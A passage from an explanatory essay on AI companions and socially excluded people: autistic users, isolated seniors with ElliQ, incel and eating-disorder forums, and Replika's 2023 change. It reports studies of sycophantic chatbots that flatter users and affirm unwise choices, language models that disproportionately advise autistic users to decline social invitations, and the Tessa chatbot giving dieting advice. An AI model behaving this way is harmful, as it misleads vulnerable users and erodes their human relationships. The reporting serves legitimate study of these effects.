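An autistic person may stop masking when talking to a chatbot but also use it to help them mask with other people. One user described wanting to tell a colleague that the user had already asked three times that week and had furious customers. ChatGPT turned this into a calm message asking the colleague to take the lead on fixing the problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that many people relied on this kind of rewording to keep their professional standing without exhausting themselves.

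At least one person came to rely too heavily on ChatGPT, using it for more and more of their messages until they couldn't send an email without it. They came to feel that algorithms were dealing with people through them, which they called "the ultimate masking".

The claim that chatbots train people to mask is therefore partly right but easy to overstate. Employers were demanding this style of email long before ChatGPT, and Jang and colleagues cite estimates that up to 85 to 90% of autistic adults are unemployed or underemployed, so refusing to soften a message can be risky. Someone who used to spend an hour rewording an email may now mask just as much with far less effort. Earlier research links masking to poor mental health, but the harm might come from the effort, from the feeling that nobody knows the real person, or from both. A chatbot reduces the effort, but if feeling unknown causes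 the harm, the chatbot could add to it by making masking so easy that people do it all the time.

### Practising with a partner who never takes offence

Chatbots misread autistic users fairly often, though critics also say that they are bad practice partners because they never misread the user. Four of the 11 workers trusted the advice less because the chatbot had guessed at their circumstances instead of asking.

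A more serious limitation is that misunderstandings with a chatbot have no consequences. The people Burke interviewed had trouble knowing when to reply, whom to trust and how to keep a friendship alive. These problems don't arise with a chatbot, which remains available even if the user takes three weeks to answer. It can give advice about them, but talking to it provides little practice in handling them.

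The counsellor in Jang and colleagues' study noticed a related problem. The chatbot's scripts were written for conversations that went well, so a worker who used one to request an adjustment, such as a quieter desk, might not know what to do if the supervisor said no. Rehearsal could address this, since a user can ask a chatbot to play a supervisor who refuses. The counsellor also thought that people need reminders close to when they use a skill, and a phone can provide those more easily than a weekly appointment.

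There is little evidence on whether practising with a chatbot helps people in real conversations. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found Reddit users in general rehearsing difficult conversations with chatbots, but such posts can't show whether rehearsing improved the real conversations. *How Technology Advances Research and Practice in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a review, describes a project that connected ChatGPT to the humanoid robot Pepper so that autistic people could act out social situations with it. The project showed that such practice was possible, but not that it helped anyone make friends.

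### Advice to stay at home

A chatbot can also discourage contact directly. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on everyday dilemmas with two options. In one, colleagues invite the user for drinks after a long day, and the user is tired but would like to get to know them. The researchers ran each dilemma with and without a statement that the user was autistic, and collected 345,000 answers, including tests of other traits.

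Mentioning autism made the models about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4% of the time when the user was autistic and 15.5% of the time otherwise.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also pulls the average up. Wohn and colleagues measure each shift as the difference between the two rates divided by the larger one, which for this model is (74.4 − 15.5) ÷ 74.4, or 0.79. The other five models had values from 0.41 to 0.53, which means they were about 1.7 to 2.1 times as likely to advise staying away (1 ÷ (1 − 0.41) is about 1.7, for example). That is still a large effect. Most of the models also became more likely to advise autistic users against going on a date, trying something new or confronting someone.

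All six models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also forced a choice between two options, but in a real conversation a chatbot might suggest going for half an hour. Caution is also sometimes good advice. When Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults, one appreciated the caution because she didn't want anyone to push her into burnout. Another was furious at an answer that discouraged asking someone out, and said such advice could do real harm. Several pointed out that autistic people differ too much for one policy to suit them all.

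The shift matters more for a companion than for a one-off question, because a companion with a memory could let a single disclosure of autism affect its advice about every later invitation. The user would have no way of noticing, since they would never see the advice a non-autistic person got. One participant suggested asking the same question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the answers. Another preferred to mention it only in temporary chats, which the chatbot wouldn't draw on later.

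### Who has to adapt?

Andrew Begel, who worked on the study of autistic workers, told Carnegie Mellon University that some people would see a chatbot for autistic employees as a practical tool, and others would see it as another demand that autistic people be the ones to adapt. The second view draws on the social model of disability, which holds that people are disabled by barriers and attitudes that society should remove.

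Researchers tend to put the burden of adapting on autistic people. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024), a review of 84 publications, found that work on technology for neurodivergent people (those who think or communicate differently from the majority, including autistic people) mostly treated them as patients and relied on stereotypes. *NeuroBridge* (2025) similarly criticizes AI communication aids and describes a system that teaches non-autistic people to understand autistic ways of speaking. This system shows that the one-sided approach is a choice by designers rather than a requirement of the technology.

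It is harder to show that chatbots have made employers or colleagues less accommodating. Four workers in Jang and colleagues' study said their workplaces had ignored or refused their requests for help, but this was before the study gave them a chatbot, so the chatbot did not cause those refusals. Chatbots could plausibly make things worse by hiding problems. A colleague who receives a calm email written with a chatbot does not learn that the sender had asked three times and was angry, or that a vague "later" was the cause. If chatbots soften every autistic employee's messages, the office may look as if it has no problem. A study could check this by tracking how many adjustments employees request and employers grant after a company introduces such a tool.

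### Preparing for people or doing without them

The same question to a chatbot can prepare a user for contact with other people or replace that contact, depending on what the user does next. For example, a user who asks what a friend meant by an odd text might then reply to the friend, or might feel better and let the friendship lapse. Hours of use and users' opinions of the chatbot can't distinguish these outcomes. Researchers would have to record whether users went on to answer a text, accept an invitation or speak to a supervisor.

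It would also help to measure whether people need less assistance over time. If rehearsal teaches something, users should eventually manage familiar kinds of conversation without it. The person who couldn't send an email without ChatGPT had come to need more help. But lasting reliance isn't always a failure. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes autistic people who used communication devices with built-in language models, which greatly reduced the physical and mental effort of communicating. Such a device can be a success even if its owner always needs it. It matters more whether the user decides what to say and whether another person hears it.

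Chatbots are good at explaining unwritten rules to autistic users, and they offer acceptance without the work of masking. They can't replace an autistic community, where members recognise each other's experiences and are useful to each other. They could help or hinder offline contact, for example by helping someone work out what to say at the pub or by advising them not to go.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from autistic adults who write fluently, and much of it concerns work. For people with physical disabilities, the case for companions still rests more on argument than on data. Rehearsing conversation does little for someone who can't go to the pub because their wheelchair won't fit through the door. A companion might keep them company that evening, but a general assistant would do more to reduce their exclusion by finding a pub with a ramp and helping them book accessible transport.

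## Older people living alone: companion robots and voice assistants

Many older people face the same barriers as younger disabled people, and they also lose company as partners and friends die. Some governments now buy companion devices for them. Local governments in South Korea have given talking dolls to older people who live alone, and New York State gives isolated older residents a tabletop robot called ElliQ. Unlike with companion apps, a public agency pays for the device and its staff decide who gets one.

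### What ElliQ does and who gets it

ElliQ looks like a small table lamp attached to a touch screen. Its maker, the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, designed it to start conversations rather than wait for a command. It might ask what someone had for dinner, remind them to take their medicine or suggest calling a relative, and it remembers their answers. It can also make video calls, and relatives can send messages and photos through an app.

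In May 2022 New York's Office for the Aging announced that it would give out more than 800 ElliQ devices free. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) explains that local staff assess candidates with questions such as how often they feel that no one really knows them well. They turn down people with dementia. According to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), users also need Wi-Fi, and the device works only in English. A caseworker told Newsday that it may not suit people with hearing problems. People who are deaf, can't afford internet access or speak only Spanish may be more excluded than those who receive an ElliQ, but they are unlikely to get one.

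People who keep ElliQ use it a lot. According to state figures reported in the Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*, they interact with it more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for a total of 23 minutes a day. That is about 45 seconds per interaction, so most must be brief, such as a greeting or a reminder. The count probably also depends on how often the designers have ElliQ speak first. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which some older people found robots that start conversations intrusive or patronising.

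### The 95% figure

According to Fortune (2023), 95% of ElliQ users said they were less lonely. The state describes this as a 95% reduction in loneliness, which sounds as if loneliness almost disappeared, but the figure includes people who felt only slightly better.

The figure comes from 107 people who had owned an ElliQ for at least 30 days (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024, *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*). It therefore excludes anyone who returned the device in the first month.

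Broadbent and colleagues give more detail about an overlapping survey of users in 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, including New York's. ElliQ itself put the questions to 278 people, and 173 answered. Of those, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Intuition Robotics, and Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, says in Demaitre (2024), *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that the company mainly ran the study.

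In *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, Andruszkiewicz (2023) gives a figure of 95.9% for what appear to be the same 173 people. She doesn't explain the difference, but she may have included people who chose a milder answer. In the paper, including those who said "somewhat better" raises the share reporting a better quality of life from 74% to 90%.

People who answered the survey had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't, so they were probably happier with it. Of those who answered, 80% felt less lonely. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the overall share would be 50%. The true figure is probably between the two.

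The survey also had no comparison group. Demaitre's article mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none, and Broadbent says in the same article that a randomised trial should come next. Case managers look for people who are lonely at the time, and some of those people would have felt better several months later without a robot. The survey also asked people to judge the robot's effect, rather than comparing their loneliness before and after they got it. People may be reluctant to say that a friendly device, supplied free by the state, hasn't helped.

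Another of the state's programmes suggests that this kind of result is easy to get. It has given out more than 24,000 robotic pets, which purr or bark but can't hold a conversation, and the state told Newsday that loneliness fell among 70% of participants. The pets may be nearly as good as talking robots, or people may tend to give favourable answers about a present they like.

Researchers have run at least one randomised trial of ElliQ. Baycrest's registry entry, *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, describes a plan to compare people who had the robot for eight weeks with people on a waiting list. The trial is complete, but it enrolled only 54 of the planned 100 people, and the entry gives no results. With 27 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations, which is large for a loneliness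 programme.

Texas is now funding research on ElliQ too. The Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) says researchers are recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with the robot for about eight weeks. They want to learn how people use it and what doesn't fit into their day. This is useful, but it won't establish whether ElliQ makes them less lonely.

### A robot with people behind it

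The best controlled evidence on older people living alone comes from Japan. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people to receive either a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks or no robot. Those who finished had an average age of 82, and 94% were women.

On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group. The difference was 3.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9), or about 0.28 standard deviations. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, so the benefit was less than half what they had considered meaningful.

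But this trial tested conversation with people through a robot, not with an AI companion. When a participant spoke to BOCCO emo, trained operators working in shifts wrote a reply, which the robot read aloud. Relatives could also send messages for it to read. Participants said that the human replies made the conversation feel authentic. Murayama and Takase think the result probably extends to automated robots, because users of those describe similar experiences. The experiment with first-year students is a reason to doubt this, because only those who texted a person became less lonely.

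The trial gives less reason to worry that AI replaces human contact. The French participants who talked to AI every day spent less time with friends and family, but the Japanese participants' contact with other people hardly changed. The Japanese participants began with about 37 meetings or calls a month, so they were lonely but not especially isolated. The interval for the change runs from a loss of 7.6 contacts a month to a gain of 7.8, so a loss of about a fifth of their contact can't be ruled out.

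SECOM, a company that provides the service, funded the trial, and its staff delivered and collected the questionnaires. The control group got no service, so the trial can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the attention that came with it.

Newer research has looked more at whether people want such devices than at whether they work. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) examines the hopes and worries of older people in Britain and Japan about a robot that generates its own replies. The study was not designed to measure whether the robot affects loneliness.

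### Video calls on an Amazon Echo

An ordinary voice assistant is a cheaper option. *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults through Different Modalities* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024) studied 34 people aged 50 to 98 who lived alone in independent living facilities. They were asked to use an Amazon Echo for at least half an hour a day for 12 weeks. Their instructions included saying good morning to it, asking for jokes and riddles, playing music, and calling people they already knew.

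Average loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation, from 1.85 to 1.65 on a four-point scale. The median fall was 0.45 among the 16 people whose Echo had a screen and 0.15 among the 18 whose Echo had only a speaker. Perceived support from family and friends also rose more in the group with screens.

Jones and colleagues mainly explain the difference with the theory that people learn better from pictures and sound together. A simpler explanation is that the screen let people see their relatives. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a participant in his sixties, referred to as Richard, who video-called his niece while she was driving a combine harvester. He hadn't seen her for a long time, and Valerie Jones, who led the study, recalls that "his face lit up".

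The study can't confirm that the calls were responsible. Music was the most common activity, and the published analysis doesn't compare people who made many calls with people who made few. Everyone in a given facility got the same type of Echo, so a friendlier atmosphere in some facilities could also explain the difference. There was also no group without a device, and participants' social lives may have been recovering anyway because pandemic restrictions had only just eased in many places.

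If the calls explain much of the benefit, the Echo helped people more as a telephone than as a companion. That would fit the HomeNet families, who did better once more of the people they cared about were online. It would also mean that the device does less for someone who has nobody to call.

### Staff, relatives and the machine

People who download a companion app usually choose it, set it up and decide when to stop using it on their own. In New York, a case manager can notice when an ElliQ robot doesn't suit its user. Leslie Rosado-Butler, a caseworker in Suffolk County, told Newsday that she had taken an ElliQ away from a man with cognitive problems. The state earns nothing when residents talk to ElliQ for longer, although it presents heavy use as a sign of success.

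ElliQ can offer to call a relative or a case manager when a user mentions a problem, but the user decides whether to make the call, and the device doesn't call emergency services automatically. Robyn Berger-Gaston, who works for a social service agency on Long Island, asked in Newsday what would happen if a user told the device they felt suicidal. A case manager who visits once a month wouldn't necessarily find out.

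The company says it wants users to remember that ElliQ is a machine. Its co-founder, Dor Skuler, told WAMC that he designed it to make clear that it is "not your friend". If someone says they love it, it might reply that this makes its processor overheat. But The Altamont Enterprise describes one of the company's promotional videos in which a user thanks ElliQ for being her friend and it answers, "Thank you for being my friend too."

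WAMC interviewed two women who had very different experiences with ElliQ. Rosemary Uzzo, who already kept in touch with friends and colleagues, found a Facebook group of other owners through ElliQ and was looking forward to organising gatherings with them. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and dislikes her surroundings, preferred ElliQ to the people she played bingo with. One Thursday she skipped bingo to stay at home and talk to it.

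This looks like the rich-get-richer pattern, with a well-connected person gaining contact and an isolated person losing some, but two interviews are too few to establish a pattern. In the survey by Broadbent and colleagues, 56% said that ElliQ helped them connect with other people, and Euronews (2023) mentions an 83-year-old in Washington state whom ElliQ helped make new friends. The bingo evening that Lipham gave up may also have been dull. But Allison Marziliano, a loneliness researcher, warned WAMC that a robot could damage the social life of someone who is already extremely lonely, and New York's screening is meant to identify lonely people.

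Lipham's case also shows what staff could add. A volunteer who visits her and enrolled her in the programme could notice that she was losing interest in going out. A case manager might be able to arrange transport, since she found it hard to leave the complex in her wheelchair.

None of these studies separates the effect of the machine from the effect of this support. A trial could do so by giving everyone the same home visit, technical help and monthly call from a case manager. Half would get ElliQ, and the other half a plain tablet set up for video calls. Any later difference between these groups in loneliness or human contact would come from the robot. A third group with ElliQ but no monthly call would show how much the calls matter. Broadbent told Demaitre that people in her experiments were more likely to follow exercise instructions from a robot than from a tablet. The robot may well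 add something, but this finding doesn't show that it makes people feel less alone.

### Devices in place of visits

The main objection to these programmes is that a government might buy robots instead of paying for visits and care. A 2020 paper on deception in social robotics, quoted in The Altamont Enterprise, warns that relatives and carers may also visit less if they believe a robot is meeting someone's need for company.

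New York's spokesman told Newsday that ElliQ was "far from a replacement for human interaction". The $2.9 million budget item that covered ElliQ also covered ride-sharing, online classes led by people, and training for family carers, according to Westside News' *NYSOFA brings ElliQ proactive care companion technology to older adults*. Fortune lists visitor programmes and phone trees among the agency's other work. These services make it less likely that ElliQ will replace human contact outright, but they don't show whether people with an ElliQ get fewer visits than they otherwise would. The state could find out by counting visits and calls before and after it delivers the device.

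Supporters can also reply that some of these people had no visitors to lose. Meredith Osta, who runs a volunteer care organisation near Albany, told The Altamont Enterprise about a woman who had nobody but her landlord to ask to be her emergency contact. For her, the realistic alternative to a robot may be no company at all. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger says in Osmonbekov's article that talking to a chatbot is "not nothing", though it can't replace rich relationships.

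However, whether a visitor comes depends partly on what the government funds. WAMC puts the cost of ElliQ at $1.4 million over two years, which is $1,750 for each of 800 devices, or about $73 a month. The phone programme that De Freitas and colleagues describe, with two to five ten-minute calls a week, would take 1.4 to 3.6 hours a month per person. At an assumed $30 an hour for the caller's time, excluding training and management, the calls would cost $43 to $108 a month. New York could therefore have bought a fair amount of human conversation for the price of the robots, if it could recruit enough callers.

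A robot has an advantage when nobody is likely to call. *Like another human being in the room*, a study of smart speakers among very old people, describes Jack, a 92-year-old who had recently lost his wife after 76 years. He saw his family every week and played Scrabble with other residents in the afternoons, but after dinner everyone went to their rooms and he felt completely alone. He used his smart speaker for music, games and help with crosswords, and after eight weeks he said that he felt less lonely and that it kept him company.

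## Incel and eating-disorder forums: when acceptance deepens exclusion

In the newsgroups that McKenna and Bargh studied, acceptance from strangers helped some people come out to their families. But in forums for incels, men who define themselves by their lack of a sexual or romantic partner, and in forums that treat eating disorders as a way of life, acceptance has led some people to hold on to beliefs or habits that make their lives worse. A chatbot can also agree with a user who holds such a belief or wants to keep such a habit, though it doesn't offer the user a group to belong to.

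### Who joins incel forums

"Incel" is short for "involuntary celibate". *The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a support network that began in 1997 and welcomed people of any gender who struggled with dating. Men's forums later took over the term. Many of their members believe in the "black pill", the idea that a man's looks decide whether he finds a partner and that nothing he does can change this. Many also blame women and feminism.

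In *The Dual Pathways Hypothesis of Incel Harm*, Costello, Whittaker and Thomas (2025) report a survey of 561 incels, 199 in Britain and 362 in the United States, with an average age of 26. Almost half (48%) gave the loneliest possible answer to all three loneliness questions. About 39% had symptoms of at least moderately severe depression, and 22% had suicidal thoughts nearly every day. About 31% scored above the threshold British doctors use to decide whether to refer someone for an autism assessment.

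Many incels were apparently excluded long before they found a forum. Speckhard, Ellenberg and colleagues surveyed 272 members of a large incel forum for *Involuntary Celibates' Experiences of and Grievance over Sexual Exclusion*, and 64% said other pupils had ostracised them at school. *One is the loneliest number* describes a 2018 poll by forum moderators in which only a third of 294 respondents said they had friends.

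A few incels have committed mass murder. About a quarter of the men surveyed by Costello and colleagues thought violence against people who harm incels was sometimes or often justified, though the average answer was between "never" and "rarely". Costello and colleagues conclude that incels are mainly a danger to themselves.

### Less lonely but hopeless

In the survey by Speckhard and colleagues, 81% of members agreed that the forum made them feel less lonely, and 93% that it made them feel understood, but 73% agreed that it made them feel hopeless. These figures include everyone who chose 3 or more on a five-point scale, so some of the agreement was mild. The forum's owner sent out the questionnaire, and Costello and colleagues note that the forum's administrator was also a co-author, which has led other researchers to question the study's independence.

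Members with stronger suicidal thoughts were more likely to say that the forum made them feel suicidal (a correlation of 0.44). On average, members did not strongly agree that it made them depressed or suicidal, so the forum may do the most harm to people who are already in danger. However, people who feel suicidal may blame the forum because they spend so much time there, even if it isn't the cause.

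Contact with other incels predicts harmful attitudes less strongly than poor mental health or belief in incel ideology does. Costello and colleagues combined misogyny, aggression and approval of violence into a single score for harmful attitudes. An increase of one standard deviation in contact with other incels went with a rise of 0.14 in that score, compared with 0.33 for poor mental health and 0.38 for belief in the ideology. Men who had more contact were not clearly more depressed or more committed to the ideology. *Predicting harm among incels (involuntary celibates)* (Whittaker, Costello and Thomas, 2024), a fuller report on the same survey, also shows no clear link between harmful attitudes and how supported men felt by other incels or how long they had belonged to the community.

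This seems to count against the idea that belonging makes incels worse. But the survey included only men who already called themselves incels, so researchers can use it to compare heavy and light users of the forums, but not members with similar men who never joined. Men whose outlook improved may also have left before the survey.

Bertani and colleagues followed 195 of the most active users of r/incels, which Reddit banned in 2017, and compared what they wrote on Reddit before and after they first posted in r/incels. Their posts and comments became more hostile on average. Hate speech rose in their posts but fell in their comments. They also moved away from leisure and support forums and towards forums about social issues, whose share of their posts rose by 85%.

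These users had commented on r/incels in at least five different months, so the study leaves out anyone who looked around and left. They were already more hostile than other Reddit users before they joined. *Incel forum users arrive angry* (Hedrih, 2025) describes another study in which many people already used incel vocabulary when they joined a forum. The forums probably attract angry men and make some of them angrier, but we can't tell from this evidence how much each process contributes.

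### Acceptance with a condition

Incel forums may do harm because members' support is conditional. *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (2024) observes that members support only people whose posts fit the ideology, and suggests that men may have to "perform extremism" to get that support. PsyPost's *Online incel forums generate dark emotional energy that reinforces toxic group identity* describes members competing over who is the ugliest or most hopeless, and dismissing or attacking hopeful posts. A member who has a good first date may therefore choose not to mention it.

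GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that incels found the ideology painful to accept but also gained comfort and self-worth from it, seeing themselves as people who knew a truth that others avoided. But someone who thinks nothing can improve his life has little reason to try. According to Neuroscience News' *Incel Culture Links Work Avoidance to Group Loyalty*, only about a quarter of members of one forum suggested studying or finding work to improve things.

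Forums and blogs that promote eating disorders combine support and harm in a similar way. In *Communicating Stigma*, Yeshua-Katz and Martins (2013) interviewed 33 people who wrote such blogs. The bloggers said blogging helped them cope with the stigma of their illness and get support from people who understood it. They also worried that their blogs might encourage the illness in others.

Gavin, Rodham and Poyer (2008), in *The Presentation of "Pro-Anorexia" in Online Group Interactions*, analysed messages on a forum where members treated anorexia as normal. They found that this strengthened the members' bond with each other and their identification with the illness. They suggest that sharing the secret online made members less likely to tell friends and family, whereas McKenna and Bargh's newsgroups made some members more likely to tell them. A parent who learns about an eating disorder may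 seek treatment for it, and a member who recovered would no longer have the illness in common with the group.

Leaving such a group can mean losing the only people who seem to understand. Monash Lens' *Men can get out of the manosphere* describes leaving as gradual and uneven, because men have to rebuild their friendships and sense of belonging elsewhere. One man realised the ideas were wrong when his peers, "regardless of gender", treated him with kindness and respect. *Disengagement from online misogynistic incel communities*, an Australian study of former incels, found that disillusionment was the strongest motive for leaving.

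Burns and Boislard (2024) analysed 28 discussions on r/IncelExit, a Reddit forum for men who want to stop being incels, and found that posters initially saw a relationship as the main way out. Later they tried to change their beliefs, and many struggled.

### What a chatbot could repeat

Talking to an AI companion involves no group pressure. A user doesn't have to compete with other members over who is the most hopeless, and nobody will mock him for getting a job. But there is also nobody else to object when the chatbot is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that when people described AI support on Reddit, other users sometimes challenged it. On an incel forum, other users would be more likely to defend the black pill, so a private conversation with a chatbot might be an improvement.

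If a man writes that no woman will ever want him, a chatbot might sympathise with his loneliness, or it might affirm his belief by agreeing that his situation is hopeless. Either reply could make him feel understood.

Neither of the surveys above covered AI companions, so any account of how incels would respond to an AI girlfriend is speculative. The AI's affection might ease a man's loneliness enough that he no longer needed the forum. He might equally conclude that only a machine would accept him, which would reinforce his belief in the black pill. He would also learn little from the AI's affection about how real people see him, just as a closeted user learns little about this from a chatbot's approval.

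### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,075 participants in total, on how a chatbot's sycophancy (its habit of flattering and agreeing) affects people's view of those close to them. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to support users' views and another to stay neutral. Tone and style were meant to be the same in both, so the comparison shows the effect of affirmation rather than of using AI.

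The researchers first asked 228 people what support they wanted. People wanted understanding and care much more from someone close to them than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), and the same was true of recognition of their strengths (0.64). Another 391 people then discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher on care (0.54) and recognition (0.73) than the others rated theirs, but not on practical advice.

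Among 592 participants, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort (0.18). It also led them to feel more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (0.26).

The longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some used no AI, while the others had 12 conversations with one about personal matters. People normally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker among those who used a sycophantic AI than among those who used a neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their contact with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against the neutral group's 5.70 (0.20 standard deviations). With a gap of that size, about 58% of the neutral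 group would be more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic group.

The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, so the chatbot did not displace human contact in the usual sense. They also felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people, and Ibrahim and colleagues think this comparison made ordinary conversations less satisfying. Three weeks may be too short for dissatisfaction to change how often people see their friends.

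The prompts may have made the effect larger than in everyday use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most harm there. On the other hand, the chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, whereas a commercial companion may store months of them.

The most relevant result for excluded people is that the effects were no stronger among participants with weaker social networks. This makes it less likely that flattery is especially harmful to people with few friends, but doesn't rule it out. For the three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues report this test only for their main outcomes, which did not include satisfaction with social contact. The sample also matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, so few participants can have been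 as isolated as the incels in the surveys.

The evidence on whether flattery makes people more resentful is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme, and another in which such a conversation made people less willing to consider their part in a conflict. But in their own experiment with 1,099 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of a neutral one did. None of these experiments tested what happens when a chatbot agrees for months that women are to blame for a man's loneliness.

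### A companion that disagrees kindly

A companion could instead help someone question the belief. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *The psychology of incels*, advises therapists to accept that a man's loneliness is real while disputing that women caused it or that his future is fixed. Therapists can also help him check his belief that everyone despises him, since incels tend to overestimate society's contempt for them. Mohiyeddini adds that nobody has yet evaluated these methods with incels.

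A chatbot might reach men who would never try this with a therapist. About half of the incels surveyed by Speckhard and colleagues had tried therapy, and only 15 of the 272 said it had made them feel better about themselves. Others dismissed it as a scam or a waste of money.

AI can change some entrenched beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024; a different Costello) had GPT-4 argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The black pill may be harder to dislodge, because it explains a man's own life and keeps him in a group of people who say they understand him.

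Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) tested Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with 700 women at high risk of developing one. Women who used it became slightly less concerned about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took Tessa offline after users reported that it had given them dieting advice.

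People may also not want a companion that disagrees with them. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues included a chatbot that questioned users' views, and people found it less understanding and less helpful than the sycophantic one. When 500 other people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

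That is only an indirect test of kind disagreement, because Ibrahim and colleagues set up the challenging chatbot to point out contradictions and flaws in users' reasoning. A companion that spent a week listening to a man's account of being bullied before questioning his conclusions might keep his attention longer.

Even if it changed his mind, he would still need people to talk to after leaving the forum. A companion could direct him to r/IncelExit, whose members include former incels who have given up the same beliefs. He could eventually help someone else to leave, though GNET points to research on both the pitfalls and the benefits of such support forums.

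## Dependence on a provider: Tumblr, Replika and GPT-4o

The company that runs an online space can close it or change its rules, as Reddit did when it banned r/incels. For someone with little other support, this can take away the only place where they feel accepted. Many transgender users of the blogging site Tumblr faced this in 2018, as have users of AI companions since. The companion users were left with less support because the companies changed the companions themselves.

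### Tumblr's ban on adult content

On 3 December 2018 Tumblr announced that it would ban adult content from 17 December. The ban covered images of genitals, "female-presenting nipples" and sex acts, according to The Conversation's *Why Tumblr’s ban on adult content is bad for LGBTQ youth*. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store the month before, after child pornography turned up on the site.

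For *Tumblr was a trans technology*, Haimson, Dame-Griff and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 people who blogged on Tumblr about their gender transition. The bloggers valued Tumblr largely because their families and friends weren't on it. One of them, Alexia, had a secret she wanted everyone to know but couldn't tell anyone. When she told people on Tumblr, they began telling her their secrets.

They also learned from each other's photos, many of which Tumblr's software classified as adult. Amos, a non-binary person of colour, had looked for pictures of how surgical scars fade on skin like theirs without finding any, and started blogging partly to provide them. Tumblr had never been ideal for trans users, since many pornographic blogs followed them, and one blogger described having to block hundreds.

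Haimson and colleagues did not track where people went after the ban, and wrote that it was unclear where trans communities would gather next. They did list some alternatives, such as Transbucket, where people could share surgical results anonymously. Fans of books and television had responded to an earlier purge on LiveJournal by building their own non-profit site, Archive of Our Own. Trans people who left Tumblr could lose their old posts and any friends they knew only by a username. But the other members still existed and presumably still wanted company, so they could find one another again elsewhere. The University of Michigan School of Information notes that Tumblr later allowed nudity again.

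### Replika becomes cold

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, and Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". Only subscribers had access to erotic role-play, but other users also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

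De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit that January and February. After the change, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that were negative rose from 25% to 38%. The researchers found no such rise at the same time in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

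The researchers also searched for signs of mental health problems, using phrases such as "I feel alone" and "I want to die". Posts containing them rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Because people also use such phrases in passing, the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, and 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Mentions of refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. Some users were clearly in serious distress, but forum posts can't show how many, since upset people are more likely to post.

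Many of the people affected were probably isolated. De Freitas and colleagues describe typical Replika users as people who want to be more social but have few friends offline, live in small towns, are going through hard times or don't fit in. In their survey of 101 users recruited from Replika forums, respondents felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close to it than to a close relative. They felt about as close to their colleagues as to the apps and brands they used.

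On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Replika let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version. Until then, some users could at least complain to others in the same position, who understood what they had lost. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

### GPT-4o is removed, restored and retired

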